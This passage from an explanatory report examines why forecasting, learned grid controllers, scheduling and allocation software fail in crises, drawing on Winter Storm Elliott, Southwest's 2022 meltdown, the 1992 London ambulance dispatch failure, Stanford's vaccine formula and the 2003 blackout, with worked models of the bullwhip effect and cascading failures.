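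PJM avoided cutting off its own customers, but it reduced exports, and its neighbours had few other sources of power because the storm covered them all. Overnight generator outages also kept PJM from refilling its pumped-storage reservoirs for the morning. TVA and five utilities in Kentucky and the Carolinas disconnected customers at different times, shedding more than 5,400 MW in total. This was the largest controlled load shedding in the history of the eastern grid. Duke Energy's cuts affected about 500,000 customers. South Carolina's regulatory staff found that Duke had significantly underestimated demand, failed to update its forecasts and suffered software failures, according to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’*.

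Winter Storm Elliott is good evidence that forecasting models fitted to recent years can fail together in rare weather, but people reviewed the forecasts and ordered the power cuts, so it isn't evidence about AI that acts alone.

### Lockdowns and later storms

Changes in people's behaviour can make a forecast wrong even when the weather is normal. The International Energy Agency estimated that electricity demand fell by 20 percent or more in several countries during the COVID-19 lockdowns of spring 2020, and weekday demand came to resemble Sunday demand. Temperature and the day of the week normally explain most of the variation in demand, but they didn't reflect this change, so models fitted to earlier years tended to forecast too much demand.

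In *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) added data on people's movements to load forecasts as a measure of economic activity. Each place had only a few days of lockdown data, so they trained a shared model on several regions in Europe and the United States. They reported that it outperformed conventional methods more than threefold. They tested it on recorded data rather than in live operation, but the result shows that a learned model can cope with a new situation if someone identifies the missing input and can obtain it quickly. A lockdown lasts for weeks, which leaves time to retrain a model, while the worst cold of Winter Storm Elliott lasted about two days.

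Forecasts can stay accurate even when cold weather drives up demand. In January 2024 PJM's demand peaked at 134,777 MW, close to the Elliott peak, and the forecast error stayed within 3 percent, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024). The January peak fell on a Wednesday rather than a holiday weekend. PJM has also reported adjusting its short-term forecasting to capture extreme weather better, so the new method, the ordinary working week, or both may have helped reduce the error.

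Winter Storm Fern, in late January 2026, was a wider test. Five days before the expected peak, PJM forecast record winter demand of 144,465 MW (Reuters, 2026). According to *Winter Storm Fern Lessons*, by NERC's chief executive (Robb, 2026), the storm was less cold than first forecast, and school and business closures reduced demand. Operators declared 26 energy emergencies between 24 January and 3 February but shed no load. About a million people still lost power, mainly because ice brought trees down on local lines.

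The only available error figures for Fern come from Enverus, which sells forecasts. It put PJM's average day-ahead error at 3.89 percent for 26 to 30 January and its own at 1.83 percent. A seller's comparison over five days it chose isn't enough to show which method is better. In March 2026 NERC and FERC were still preparing their joint review. Robb also credits better winter preparation of power plants and a stronger gas supply for the absence of load shedding, so that absence is weak evidence of how good the forecasts were.

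### AI weather models and record extremes

Weather forecasting is changing. Traditional models calculate the atmosphere's motion from physical equations. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather, produce forecasts much faster, and are now more accurate on many standard tests.

Record-breaking weather is a harder test because the training data contains nothing as extreme for that place. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models tended to forecast record cold as too mild, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more.

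A grid's demand model may already underestimate the effect of cold, so if the weather forecast fed into it is too mild, the two errors add up. Physics-based forecasts can also be too mild. ERCOT's head of system operations said that Winter Storm Elliott's cold came "deeper and quicker than the national weather models were forecasting".

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the cause more directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed the strongest cyclones from a model's training data and found that it could not predict the strength of such storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could apply what it had learned from other basins. More varied data can therefore help, provided that a comparable event has happened somewhere.

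### How a controller learns by trial and error

A forecast leaves the decision to someone else, whereas a learned controller chooses an action. Researchers usually train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which ERCOT describes as trial and error with rewards and penalties. At each step the controller receives the state of a simulated grid, such as the load on each line, and picks an action. The simulator calculates the result and returns a reward. Over many simulated days, training adjusts the controller to increase the total

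r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Training takes place in simulation because trial and error on a real grid would black out real customers. The controller therefore adapts to the simulator, including anything its designers left out.

One use of trained controllers is grid switching. A substation often has two busbars, the heavy conductors that join its lines, and moving a line from one to the other redirects power without disconnecting anyone. But ten connections can be divided between two busbars in 512 ways, and two such substations together have 262,144 combinations. Human operators rely on a small set of arrangements they know. Software that checks every combination may be too slow, but a trained controller can pick out promising ones almost at once.

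The French transmission operator RTE has tested this idea since 2019 in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 round, which drew more than 300 participants. Controllers had to keep a simulated grid running through several scenarios. In one track, an opponent disconnected lines without warning, and in the other the share of renewable power varied.

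The best entries did much better than the baseline of leaving the grid alone, and the organisers described one performance by the winner as superhuman, but the winning controller did not keep the grid running through every scenario. Leading entries also used the simulator during operation. The learned part proposed a few actions, and the simulator checked them by calculating the resulting power flows before the controller acted. This design is sensible, but the calculation relied on the accurate map of the grid available in the competition, and after a storm operators may not know which lines are still standing.

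### Learned emergency load shedding

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has worked on emergencies that unfold faster. After a short circuit, air-conditioner motors can stall and draw so much current that the voltage stays low. Conventional relays disconnect a fixed amount of demand if the voltage remains below a set level for a set time. Engineers choose these settings in advance, based on a few typical or worst cases.

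Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to decide where and when to cut demand as the voltage changed. They reported that it performed well under varying conditions on a standard 39-node grid model. PNNL researchers later extended the approach to a 300-node model and reported that it generalised well and trained faster than a common alternative.

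The reward determines how readily such a controller cuts people off. Suppose the controller loses one point for each megawatt it disconnects and 50 points for each second of low voltage. Cutting 40 MW to restore the voltage one second sooner would then raise its score by 10 points. If the penalty for low voltage were 30 points per second, the same cut would lower its score by 10 points. In both cases, a megawatt cut from a hospital counts the same as a megawatt cut from a car park unless the designers weight them differently.

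*Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), from PNNL, acknowledges that existing learned controllers performed poorly across varied grid conditions and faults and could not adapt quickly to new ones. PNNL's researchers trained a controller on many grid conditions and faults so that it could adjust to unfamiliar ones with little extra experience. It outperformed both earlier learned controllers and model-predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best action from a model of the grid.

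These controller results from L2RPN and PNNL all come from simulation. They show that reinforcement learning can quickly find good actions on a grid that its simulator represents well, but not how often a controller would take a damaging action on a real grid with failed sensors, wrong settings and faults that nobody simulated. The European project AI4REALNET, which began in 2023, is developing AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control and studying how operators and AI can share decisions. It also relies on simulated environments, so it can provide evidence about cooperation with operators sooner than evidence about real emergencies.

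### Where AI could help during an emergency

Speed is the strongest argument for learned control. A trained controller chooses an action in a fraction of a second, while an optimiser may take longer. This matters because low voltage can spread before an operator has read the alarm. A fixed relay is just as fast, so the case for AI depends on whether it disconnects fewer customers or handles more kinds of fault. So far, researchers have tested this only in simulations.

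AI may also ease operators' workload without controlling anything. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. Operators may have to do several urgent tasks at once and in the right order. The PNNL paper recommends software that traces the alarms to their source and helps operators prioritize. If the software ranks an alarm wrongly, operators can still check the full list, although they may not have time. The paper also recommends that any new control-room tool let users take manual control when it malfunctions.

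These benefits are plausible, but they have been proposed, not measured, and the same is true of the faster decisions that ERCOT expects. Forecasting has the best evidence from real operation because every forecast can later be checked against actual demand. An operator can use those records to compare a learned model with the existing method on the ten worst days of the past decade, training each model only on data from before the day being tested.

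## Why supply chains and emergency allocation systems fail in a crisis

Shops and factories also forecast demand, but they discover their errors more slowly than grid operators do. Goods ordered today may take weeks to arrive, so ordering software has to plan for demand over that whole period. Suppliers base their forecasts on the orders they receive, so a firm's forecasting errors carry over into its suppliers' forecasts.

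### How ordering software amplifies a change in demand

Under a common ordering rule, software forecasts average weekly sales each week and multiplies the forecast by the lead time, which is the number of weeks between placing an order and receiving the goods. It adds some safety stock to set a target for goods in the store and on their way, then orders enough to reach that target. If the forecast hasn't changed, the order replaces last week's sales. If the forecast has risen, the order also includes extra stock to cover the lead time at the new rate.

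Suppose a shop has been selling 1,000 boxes of masks a week. The lead time is four weeks, and the forecast is the average of the last eight weeks' sales. Sales then jump to 1,200 and stay there. After one week, the average has risen by 25 boxes and the stock target by 100. The shop orders 1,300 boxes, 1,200 to replace what it sold and 100 to build up stock. It orders the same amount every week until the average reaches 1,200 after eight weeks.

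The wholesaler receives orders of 1,300 and applies the same rule to them, and the manufacturer then applies it to the wholesaler's orders. The table leaves out safety stock and any delay in passing on orders.

| Boxes per week | Before | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's sales | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Shop's orders | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Wholesaler's orders | 1,000 | 1,450 | 1,150 | 1,200 |
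| Manufacturer's orders for materials | 1,000 | 1,675 | 1,000 | 1,225 |

A lasting 20 percent rise in mask sales has made orders for materials rise 67.5 percent and then fall back to their old level. A manufacturer that hired staff in week 3 might lay them off in week 9, even though customers are still buying more masks than before.

This amplification is called the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, derived a minimum size for it. If demand in each period is independent of the last and the forecast is a moving average, then

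order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

where L is the lead time and p is the number of periods in the average. The formula follows from the ordering rule. Without safety stock, each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest sales minus L/p times the sales that have just dropped out of the average. The two sales figures are independent, so their variances add, which gives (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², the same expression as above. Adjustments to the safety stock can add more variation, which is why the result is a minimum.

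With L = 4 and p = 8, the ratio is at least 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the standard deviation of orders is at least about 1.6 times that of sales. Averaging over 16 weeks lowers the bound on the ratio to about 1.6, but the forecast then takes twice as long to catch up with a real change. If a crisis doubles the lead time to eight weeks and the forecast still averages over eight weeks, the bound rises to 5.

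Lead times also become harder to predict in a crisis. *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect* (Michna and Nielsen, 2013) found that having to forecast them adds two further terms that increase the amplification. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2017) extended the analysis to demand that is correlated from one period to the next. These results are for moving-average forecasts. A learned model may amplify less if it recognises a brief rush as temporary, or more if it mistakes the rush for a lasting trend.

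A supplier with many customers normally has some protection from swings in demand, because high orders from some customers offset low orders from others. If orders from 100 shops each vary independently by 10 boxes (one standard deviation), the total varies by only 100 boxes, compared with 1,000 if all the orders rise and fall together. Orders from shops that share a forecasting model can move together when the model responds to something the shops have in common, such as one vendor's national forecast or a rush that reaches every shop in the same week. Sharing the model isn't enough by itself, since each shop enters its own sales. Shops with different models would at least react at different speeds.

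### Retail forecasts in the pandemic

A rush of this kind reached shops in many countries in early 2020. That May, Will Douglas Heaven reported in *MIT Technology Review* that products related to COVID-19 had filled Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries in less than a week. He also described an Indian supplier of sauces and condiments whose automated inventory system broke down when customers began to order in bulk. The system's sales forecasts no longer matched actual sales because its training data contained no such spike, and the company needed outside help to fix it.

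In mid-March, Amazon manually changed its priorities and, for about three weeks, stopped accepting most non-essential goods from outside sellers into its warehouses to make room for household staples and medical supplies. That decision could not have come from a sales forecast, which estimates how much of a product people will buy, not how badly they need it.

Some retailers later had the opposite problem of too much stock. In May 2022 the US chain Target reported 43 percent more inventory than a year earlier, and in June it said it would cancel orders and cut prices to clear the excess. Shoppers had started buying other things while goods ordered months before were still arriving. This resembles the later weeks in the table, but managers made many of the buying decisions, so it is better evidence about delays and over-ordering than about AI.

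The pandemic also left forecasters with misleading training data. A model that learns yearly patterns may predict another rush on toilet paper the next March unless someone removes or labels those weeks. The documentation for Prophet, a free forecasting program from Meta, now suggests treating lockdowns as one-off holidays so that the model doesn't predict their return. This keeps an old shock out of the forecast but doesn't help predict a new one. Retailers seldom publish their forecast errors, so it is hard to tell how much better they would cope today.

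### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

An airline also has to keep people and equipment in the right places, and it has hours rather than weeks to correct a mistake. Winter Storm Elliott, which strained the eastern grid, hit Southwest's Denver operation on the night of 21 December 2022.

Southwest relied on two optimisation programs. One, nicknamed the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers after a disruption but took little account of crews. The other, General Electric's SkySolver, assigned pilots and flight attendants. Their plans could contradict each other, according to *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (Murray, 2023). Murray was not a neutral witness, because he was president of the pilots' union, which had criticised the crew-scheduling system for years. But Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, also told senators that the crew software had been overwhelmed,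 according to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023).

By the morning of 22 December, Southwest's schedulers had made plans to deal with the night's delays, but a wave of last-minute cancellations forced them to start again. If a plan takes an hour to prepare and the schedule changes every ten minutes, the plan is out of date before anyone can use it. Murray quotes Southwest's chief executive as saying the software had to solve problems that were "already in the past".

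Crews fell back on the telephone, calling schedulers to report where they were and ask what to do next, and some waited for hours. As the records of crew locations became less accurate, schedulers had to track crews by hand, which led to more calls. KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* reports that dispatchers even sent messages to cockpit computers asking which crew was on board. The hotel booking system for crews could not handle so many sudden changes either, and crew members without a room could not get the rest they needed before flying again.

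On 26 December Southwest cut its schedule by more than half for several days to recover. Staff matched crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. Murray says almost all of the cancelled flights had an assigned captain and first officer. He also says that between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and that the airline flew 517 empty aircraft to get planes and crews back into position.

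Murray counted 16,700 cancellations. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) gives 16,900, though the legal order behind it uses that number for flights cancelled or significantly delayed. Both documents put the number of affected passengers at more than two million.

Southwest and the union disagreed about the cause. Watterson called poor preparation for winter weather the root cause and said that a software fix would go live the next day. Koenig reported that Southwest's estimate of how many planes it could de-ice was wrong for this storm. Murray said other airlines used SkySolver in the same storm without trouble, and blamed Southwest's outdated scheduling practices. He also described a similar breakdown in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations. De-icing could not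 have been the problem then, so poor winter preparation is unlikely to be the full explanation. The weather probably caused the first cancellations, and the software and telephones determined how long the recovery took.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for its treatment of passengers, including inadequate help by telephone, late flight notifications and late refunds. It made no finding about the crew software, and the department closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without reaching a conclusion. Southwest denied breaking the law. The order also describes a refund website that rejected requests with small typing errors, such as the letter O in place of a zero. The website didn't tell customers about the rejections, so thousands of people believed they had applied successfully.

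Southwest has since spent $112.4 million on its control centre, including optimisation tools for getting aircraft and crews back on schedule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) accepted this spending in place of the last $11 million of the fine. Southwest ranked third of the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department attributes the improvement to the investment. But these rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they are weak evidence of how the airline would handle another storm like Elliott.

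### The London Ambulance Service, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service had a similar breakdown without a storm. On 26 October 1992 it began to rely fully on new dispatch software, which followed fixed rules to propose the closest available ambulance. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the design needed near-perfect information about where each vehicle was and whether it was free. The service lacked this information because radio black spots and overloaded channels blocked some updates, and crews under pressure sometimes pressed the wrong status button.

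The same software had been in use for months with more human help. Staff had paper copies of each call, and the person choosing an ambulance worked alongside a radio operator, so they could correct a wrong position or override a poor suggestion. On 26 October managers kept the software unchanged but removed the paper, separated these two jobs and required staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed, which made its errors harder for staff to correct.

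Few calls came in at first, and staff coped. As the day became busier, the software used wrong ambulance positions and statuses, so it sent two ambulances to one incident or chose a distant one when another was nearer. This left fewer ambulances for the next call, and the software took longer to find one because it had to search farther away. Patients waited longer and called again. The long journeys frustrated crews, and the inquiry thought this may have led them to press buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle from the one assigned, which would have made the software's information even less accurate.

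A second loop was in the control room. When the software could not reconcile its information, it produced an exception message for a person to resolve. Unresolved exceptions generated more exceptions, and the growing list slowed the system. Messages scrolled off the top of the screen before anyone dealt with them. The average wait for callers to get an answer peaked at about ten minutes.

Two attempts to relieve the pressure had harmful side effects. Staff cleared the exception list to speed up the system, which probably increased the number of incidents with no ambulance on the way. Managers also told crews to keep voice messages to a minimum. This freed radio capacity and more data messages got through, but crews and dispatchers could no longer use the radio to correct wrong assignments.

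Two days after the launch, the health secretary told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992), but the inquiry disagreed. On 26 and 27 October the service carried fewer emergency patients than the daily average for the month, and calls were only 6 percent above average after the inquiry adjusted for the extra repeat calls. Much of the apparent surge came from people calling to ask where their ambulance was. Some news outlets linked patients' deaths to the failure, but the inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

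Staff returned to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer system crashed. A programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent out and never released it. The standby server did not take over, because nobody had tested the switchover with the printers the service was now using. Staff switched to paper, and there was little disruption because it was a quiet hour.

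The dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017. By then the service had several layers of contingency plans for IT failures as well as major incidents, according to the London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017).

The 1992 software used no machine learning, but a learned dispatch model would also depend on vehicle positions and crew reports. If it sent ambulances on unnecessary journeys, callers would still ring back. In a real disaster, the loop would start with more calls waiting and fewer ambulances free.

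### Stanford's vaccine rule, December 2020

When supplies run short, allocation software determines who waits. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had to choose which employees would receive its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents (doctors in specialist training) were on the list. Some higher-ranking doctors with less exposure to patients came ahead of them, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020).

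Stanford's vaccine allocation method, which it called an algorithm, was a fixed scoring formula, according to STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020). It gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48. The factors included age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state health guidelines, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*.

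Residents lost points because they were younger than most senior doctors and because they had no assigned "location", such as a particular nursing unit, since they move between departments. According to an email described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), the missing location counted as zero points. The formula therefore treated unknown exposure as no exposure, even though residents were among the staff who put breathing tubes into COVID-19 patients.

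Each factor probably looked reasonable on its own. Age, for example, raised the risk of severe illness. The fault was much easier to see in the finished list, since counting the selected employees by job would have taken minutes and shown that only seven were residents. Other hospitals started with employees' exposure to the virus. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco gave priority to those with the most patient contact, including janitors, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*.

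Residents noticed the problem before vaccinations began, but the hospital's vaccine task force allegedly left the list unchanged when they raised it. Staff protested the following day. The hospital's chief medical officer apologised, and Stanford dropped the formula and gave more doses to front-line residents. Stanford also expected to have enough vaccine for all its front-line workers by the end of the month, so most of those left out would have had only a short wait. If a treatment were scarcer, a correction two weeks later could be useless.

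### AI damage maps in disaster relief

Relief organisations now use machine-learning models to help decide where to look first. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab analysed satellite photographs of Mandalay. The Associated Press reported that the lab identified 515 buildings with 80 to 100 percent damage and another 1,524 with 20 to 80 percent. Clouds covered the city at first, so the analysts had to wait for another satellite pass. They built a model specifically for Mandalay instead of using a general one.

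This was decision support, and Microsoft described the results as a preliminary guide that people on the ground would need to verify. The map could speed up a search by directing teams to the worst streets. But satellite images show mostly roofs, and a building that has lost its ground floor may look intact from above. If teams visit only the marked buildings, nobody will discover the damaged ones the model missed. Sending a few teams to unmarked streets would help check for these, though it would take some time away from rescues.

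### Old data, normal objectives and too many exceptions

Three weaknesses recur in these cases, although not equally.

| Case | Kind of software | Out-of-date or missing information | Objective suited to normal times | Exceptions left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail ordering, 2020 | Averages and learned forecasts | Sales from before the rush | Meet expected sales with little stock | Bulk orders and empty shelves |
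| Southwest, 2022 | Optimisation | Where crews were | Repair a mostly intact schedule | Crews calling for new assignments |
| London, 1992 | Fixed logic | Where ambulances were and which were free | Send the closest free vehicle | Error messages and repeat calls |
| Stanford, 2020 | Fixed formula | Where residents worked | Rank staff by their records | Complaints about the list |

Data becomes useless sooner when the situation is changing quickly. A crew list from an hour ago is good enough on a calm day but may be worthless during a wave of cancellations. Average data quality over a year hides this, so a better measure is how old each input is when the software uses it, taken from the busiest hours on record. Missing values need separate attention because software may turn them into ordinary numbers, as happened at Stanford.

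Even with accurate data, a system can fail if its objective doesn't suit a crisis. Low stocks save money while deliveries are reliable, and sending the closest ambulance makes sense while others remain nearby. In a shortage, someone has to decide whether to hold back reserves or serve the most urgent cases first. Amazon's managers made such a decision in March 2020, when they overrode the usual flow of goods. Agreeing on who may do this and what the new priorities will be is easier before an emergency than during one.

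Old data and an unsuitable objective both create exceptions that staff must clear when they are already busy. In London and at Southwest, the exceptions arrived faster than people could clear them. At Stanford, the complaint was simple and came before the first injection, so more staff would not have helped unless one of them had the authority to stop the list.

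## How a control failure spreads through the grid and into other services

At Southwest and in London, failures spread through people, as crews waited for assignments and patients called again. On a power grid, the equipment itself can spread a failure, and much faster.

### How losing one line overloads the others

Suppose four identical lines supply a city. Each can safely carry 90 MW and is carrying 70. If one fails, the city still draws 280 MW, so the other three carry 93.3 MW each. That is above their limit, so they trip (disconnect automatically) and the city loses power. If each line had been carrying 65 MW, the remaining three would have carried 86.7 MW each and stayed connected.

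| Load on each of four lines | After losing one line | After losing two lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | 93.3 MW, overloaded | 140 MW, overloaded |
| 65 MW | 86.7 MW, holds | 130 MW, overloaded |
| 45 MW | 60 MW, holds | 90 MW, just holds |

The highest load at which four equal lines can safely lose one is 67.5 MW, three quarters of the 90 MW limit. For n equal lines, it is (n − 1)/n of the limit. On a normal day, 65 MW and 70 MW look equally safe because both are well below the limit. Operators can tell them apart only by checking the N-1 rule, which covers the loss of only one line at a time. A storm can bring down a second line before operators have adjusted to losing the first.

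There is usually some warning before a real line fails. An overloaded line heats up over minutes, stretches and sags towards the ground. Many lines also have a higher emergency limit for short periods. Operators can use this time to reduce the load if they know about the problem.

Spare capacity costs money, so operators have a good commercial reason to use AI to run lines closer to their limits. Carrying 280 MW instead of 260 MW over the same four lines could replace 20 MW of more expensive local generation. Cost-minimising software will stop at 67.5 MW per line if it applies the N-1 rule and has the correct limit. The true limit changes with the weather, because wind cools the lines, and a learned model may estimate it hour by hour. If the model puts the limit at 95 MW, a load of 70 MW per line passes the N-1 check, since three quarters of 95 is about 71. If the wind has dropped and the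 true limit is 85 MW, the highest safe load is only about 64 MW. All four lines can still carry 70 MW each, so nobody will notice the error until one of them fails.

Fixed limits can have the same fault. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had assumed a wind of 1.9 metres per second when it calculated summer emergency limits for many of its lines. On the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was between 0 and 0.6 metres per second. A model using live weather data might have given lower, safer limits that day. Buyers of such a model should ask how far it overestimates the limit on hot, still days, because its average error is a poor guide to its error on those days.

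### How many failures follow from one

Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer, and his colleagues describe cascades with a branching process, a kind of model that mathematicians first used to study how family names die out. Each failure causes λ further failures on average, and each of those can cause more. Starting from one failure, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1. With λ = 0.8 the expected total is 5, and with λ = 0.9 it is 10. If λ reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and in practice the cascade could continue until it ran out of lines or reached a part of the grid with more room.

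Measured values of λ are much lower on average. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) grouped recorded line outages into generations of parents and children and found a λ of 0.28, which gives about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. About 74 percent of events involved a single line, and only 0.7 percent involved ten or more. But cascading made events with more than five outages about ten times as likely as they would have been from the initial outages alone.

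A modest rise in λ increases the average number of failures slightly but makes large cascades much more likely. If λ rose from 0.28 to 0.4, the expected total would grow by only a fifth, from about 1.4 to 1.7. But the chance of one failure growing into ten or more would rise roughly tenfold, from about 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 270, assuming that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution (a standard choice for counts of random events). An operator that let AI load its lines more heavily could therefore see almost no change in its yearly outage figures while the risk of a large blackout grew. According to *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016), the sizes of large North American blackouts follow a power law, so very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

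*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) notes that the model contains no network map, power flows or operator responses. The model therefore can't show which line to strengthen or whether a quick decision would have ended the cascade. Using a single λ also assumes that the tenth failure spreads like the first, although the grid is weaker by then. In the four-line example, the number of further failures jumps from none to three between 65 MW and 70 MW. A λ measured mostly in calm conditions may be far too low for a storm.

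In return, the model needs much less data than a detailed simulation. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) argues that when a detailed model isn't feasible, an approximate one is better than ignoring cascades. This argument seems right for comparing a grid's records before and after it adopts a new controller, although large cascades are so rare that the comparison could take many years.

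### Networks that need each other

The branching model can count failures in several systems, but it doesn't represent how one network depends on another. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2009; published 2010) models this dependence. In the simplest version, each node in one network, such as a power station, is paired with one node in another, such as a communications server. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some power stations fail at random, their servers fail too. This cuts off other servers, whose power stations then fail, and the process continues until no more nodes are lost.

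A review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), explains that a single network breaks up gradually as more nodes fail, while two interdependent ones can collapse abruptly. The mathematics is fairly simple when nodes are linked at random. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failures, k the average number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. For a single network

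S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

and for the interdependent pair

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node is connected to the main body of its network. The pair's equation squares it because the node's partner must be connected too. With four links per node, the working part of the single network shrinks as nodes fail at random, but it doesn't disappear until 75 percent of them have been removed. The pair collapses at about 39 percent, when the share of nodes still working suddenly drops from about 31 percent to almost none.

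Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a design that protects a single network can weaken a pair of interdependent networks. A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well, because most failures hit minor nodes. In such a pair, a hub may rely on a minor node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

Power engineers object that such models track connections but leave out the physics of electricity, and real lines can overload while everything is still connected. A separated part of a real grid can also keep running if it has enough generation of its own, which is called islanding. Most of New England kept its power this way in 2003. A power station usually keeps running when it loses its data link because its governor still works, and telephone masts have batteries. These objections are strong enough that the 39 percent threshold should not be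 applied to a real grid. The models are more useful as a warning about tight dependence. Another paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers networks that depend on each other only partly. In this family of models, a weak enough dependence makes the decline gradual again. In practice, batteries and local controls weaken the dependence.

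### North America, 2003: an alarm program fails silently

Three large blackouts grew from local problems into regional ones in different ways. AI caused none of them. The automatic equipment involved used conventional software and fixed logic, and people made many of the important decisions.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, with a combined demand of 61,800 MW. Some places had no power for four days. The trouble began in FirstEnergy's control room at about 2:14 p.m., when the program that alerts operators to changes on the grid stopped working. Nothing alerted the operators to this failure, so the lack of alarms seemed normal.

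The Register (2004) reported that the cause was a race condition, a programming error in which the result depends on the exact timing of two processes. Two processes could write to the same data at the same time, but only for a few milliseconds. Engineers took about eight weeks after the blackout to find the error, and they had to slow the program down to reproduce it. Ordinary testing before installation could easily have missed it.

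When the main server stopped at 2:41 p.m., its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to the backup server, which failed in the same way 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m., and diagnostics showed everything running. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians didn't check with the operators, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, sometimes took up to 59 seconds.

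FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to its neighbours. One neighbour, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The regional coordinator, MISO, could not make up for the missing alarms because its state estimator (software that calculates the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements) was not working properly, partly because it had no data showing that another utility's line was out of service.

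Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's major lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. They were carrying only 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency limits, so overload was not the direct cause. Their power moved to other lines, as in the four-line example, and smaller lines began to overload, sag and trip. At 4:05:57 p.m. another major line, Sammis–Star, tripped at more than 120 percent of its limit. A relay disconnected the line, as its settings required, after measuring low voltage and high current, a combination that also occurs in a distant short circuit.

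The cascade then became too fast for people to stop. Similar relays on other lines also responded to overloads as if they were short circuits, which sped up the spread. Within seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The cascade ended where denser networks could absorb the disturbance and where separated areas had enough generation, sometimes with the help of fast automatic load shedding.

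Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about one fortieth of the demand eventually lost, could have prevented the wider blackout if done before the Sammis–Star line tripped. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to make the cut, and its operators did not try to make it manually. They had 24 minutes between losing the third major line and losing Sammis–Star, but for much of that time they did not know how serious the situation was.

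NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejected the alarm processor's failure as an explanation. Trimmed trees or better emergency training might have prevented the blackout despite the software error. But the silent alarms also mattered, because they deprived the operators of most of the time in which they could have acted.

### Texas, 2021: gas and electricity fail together

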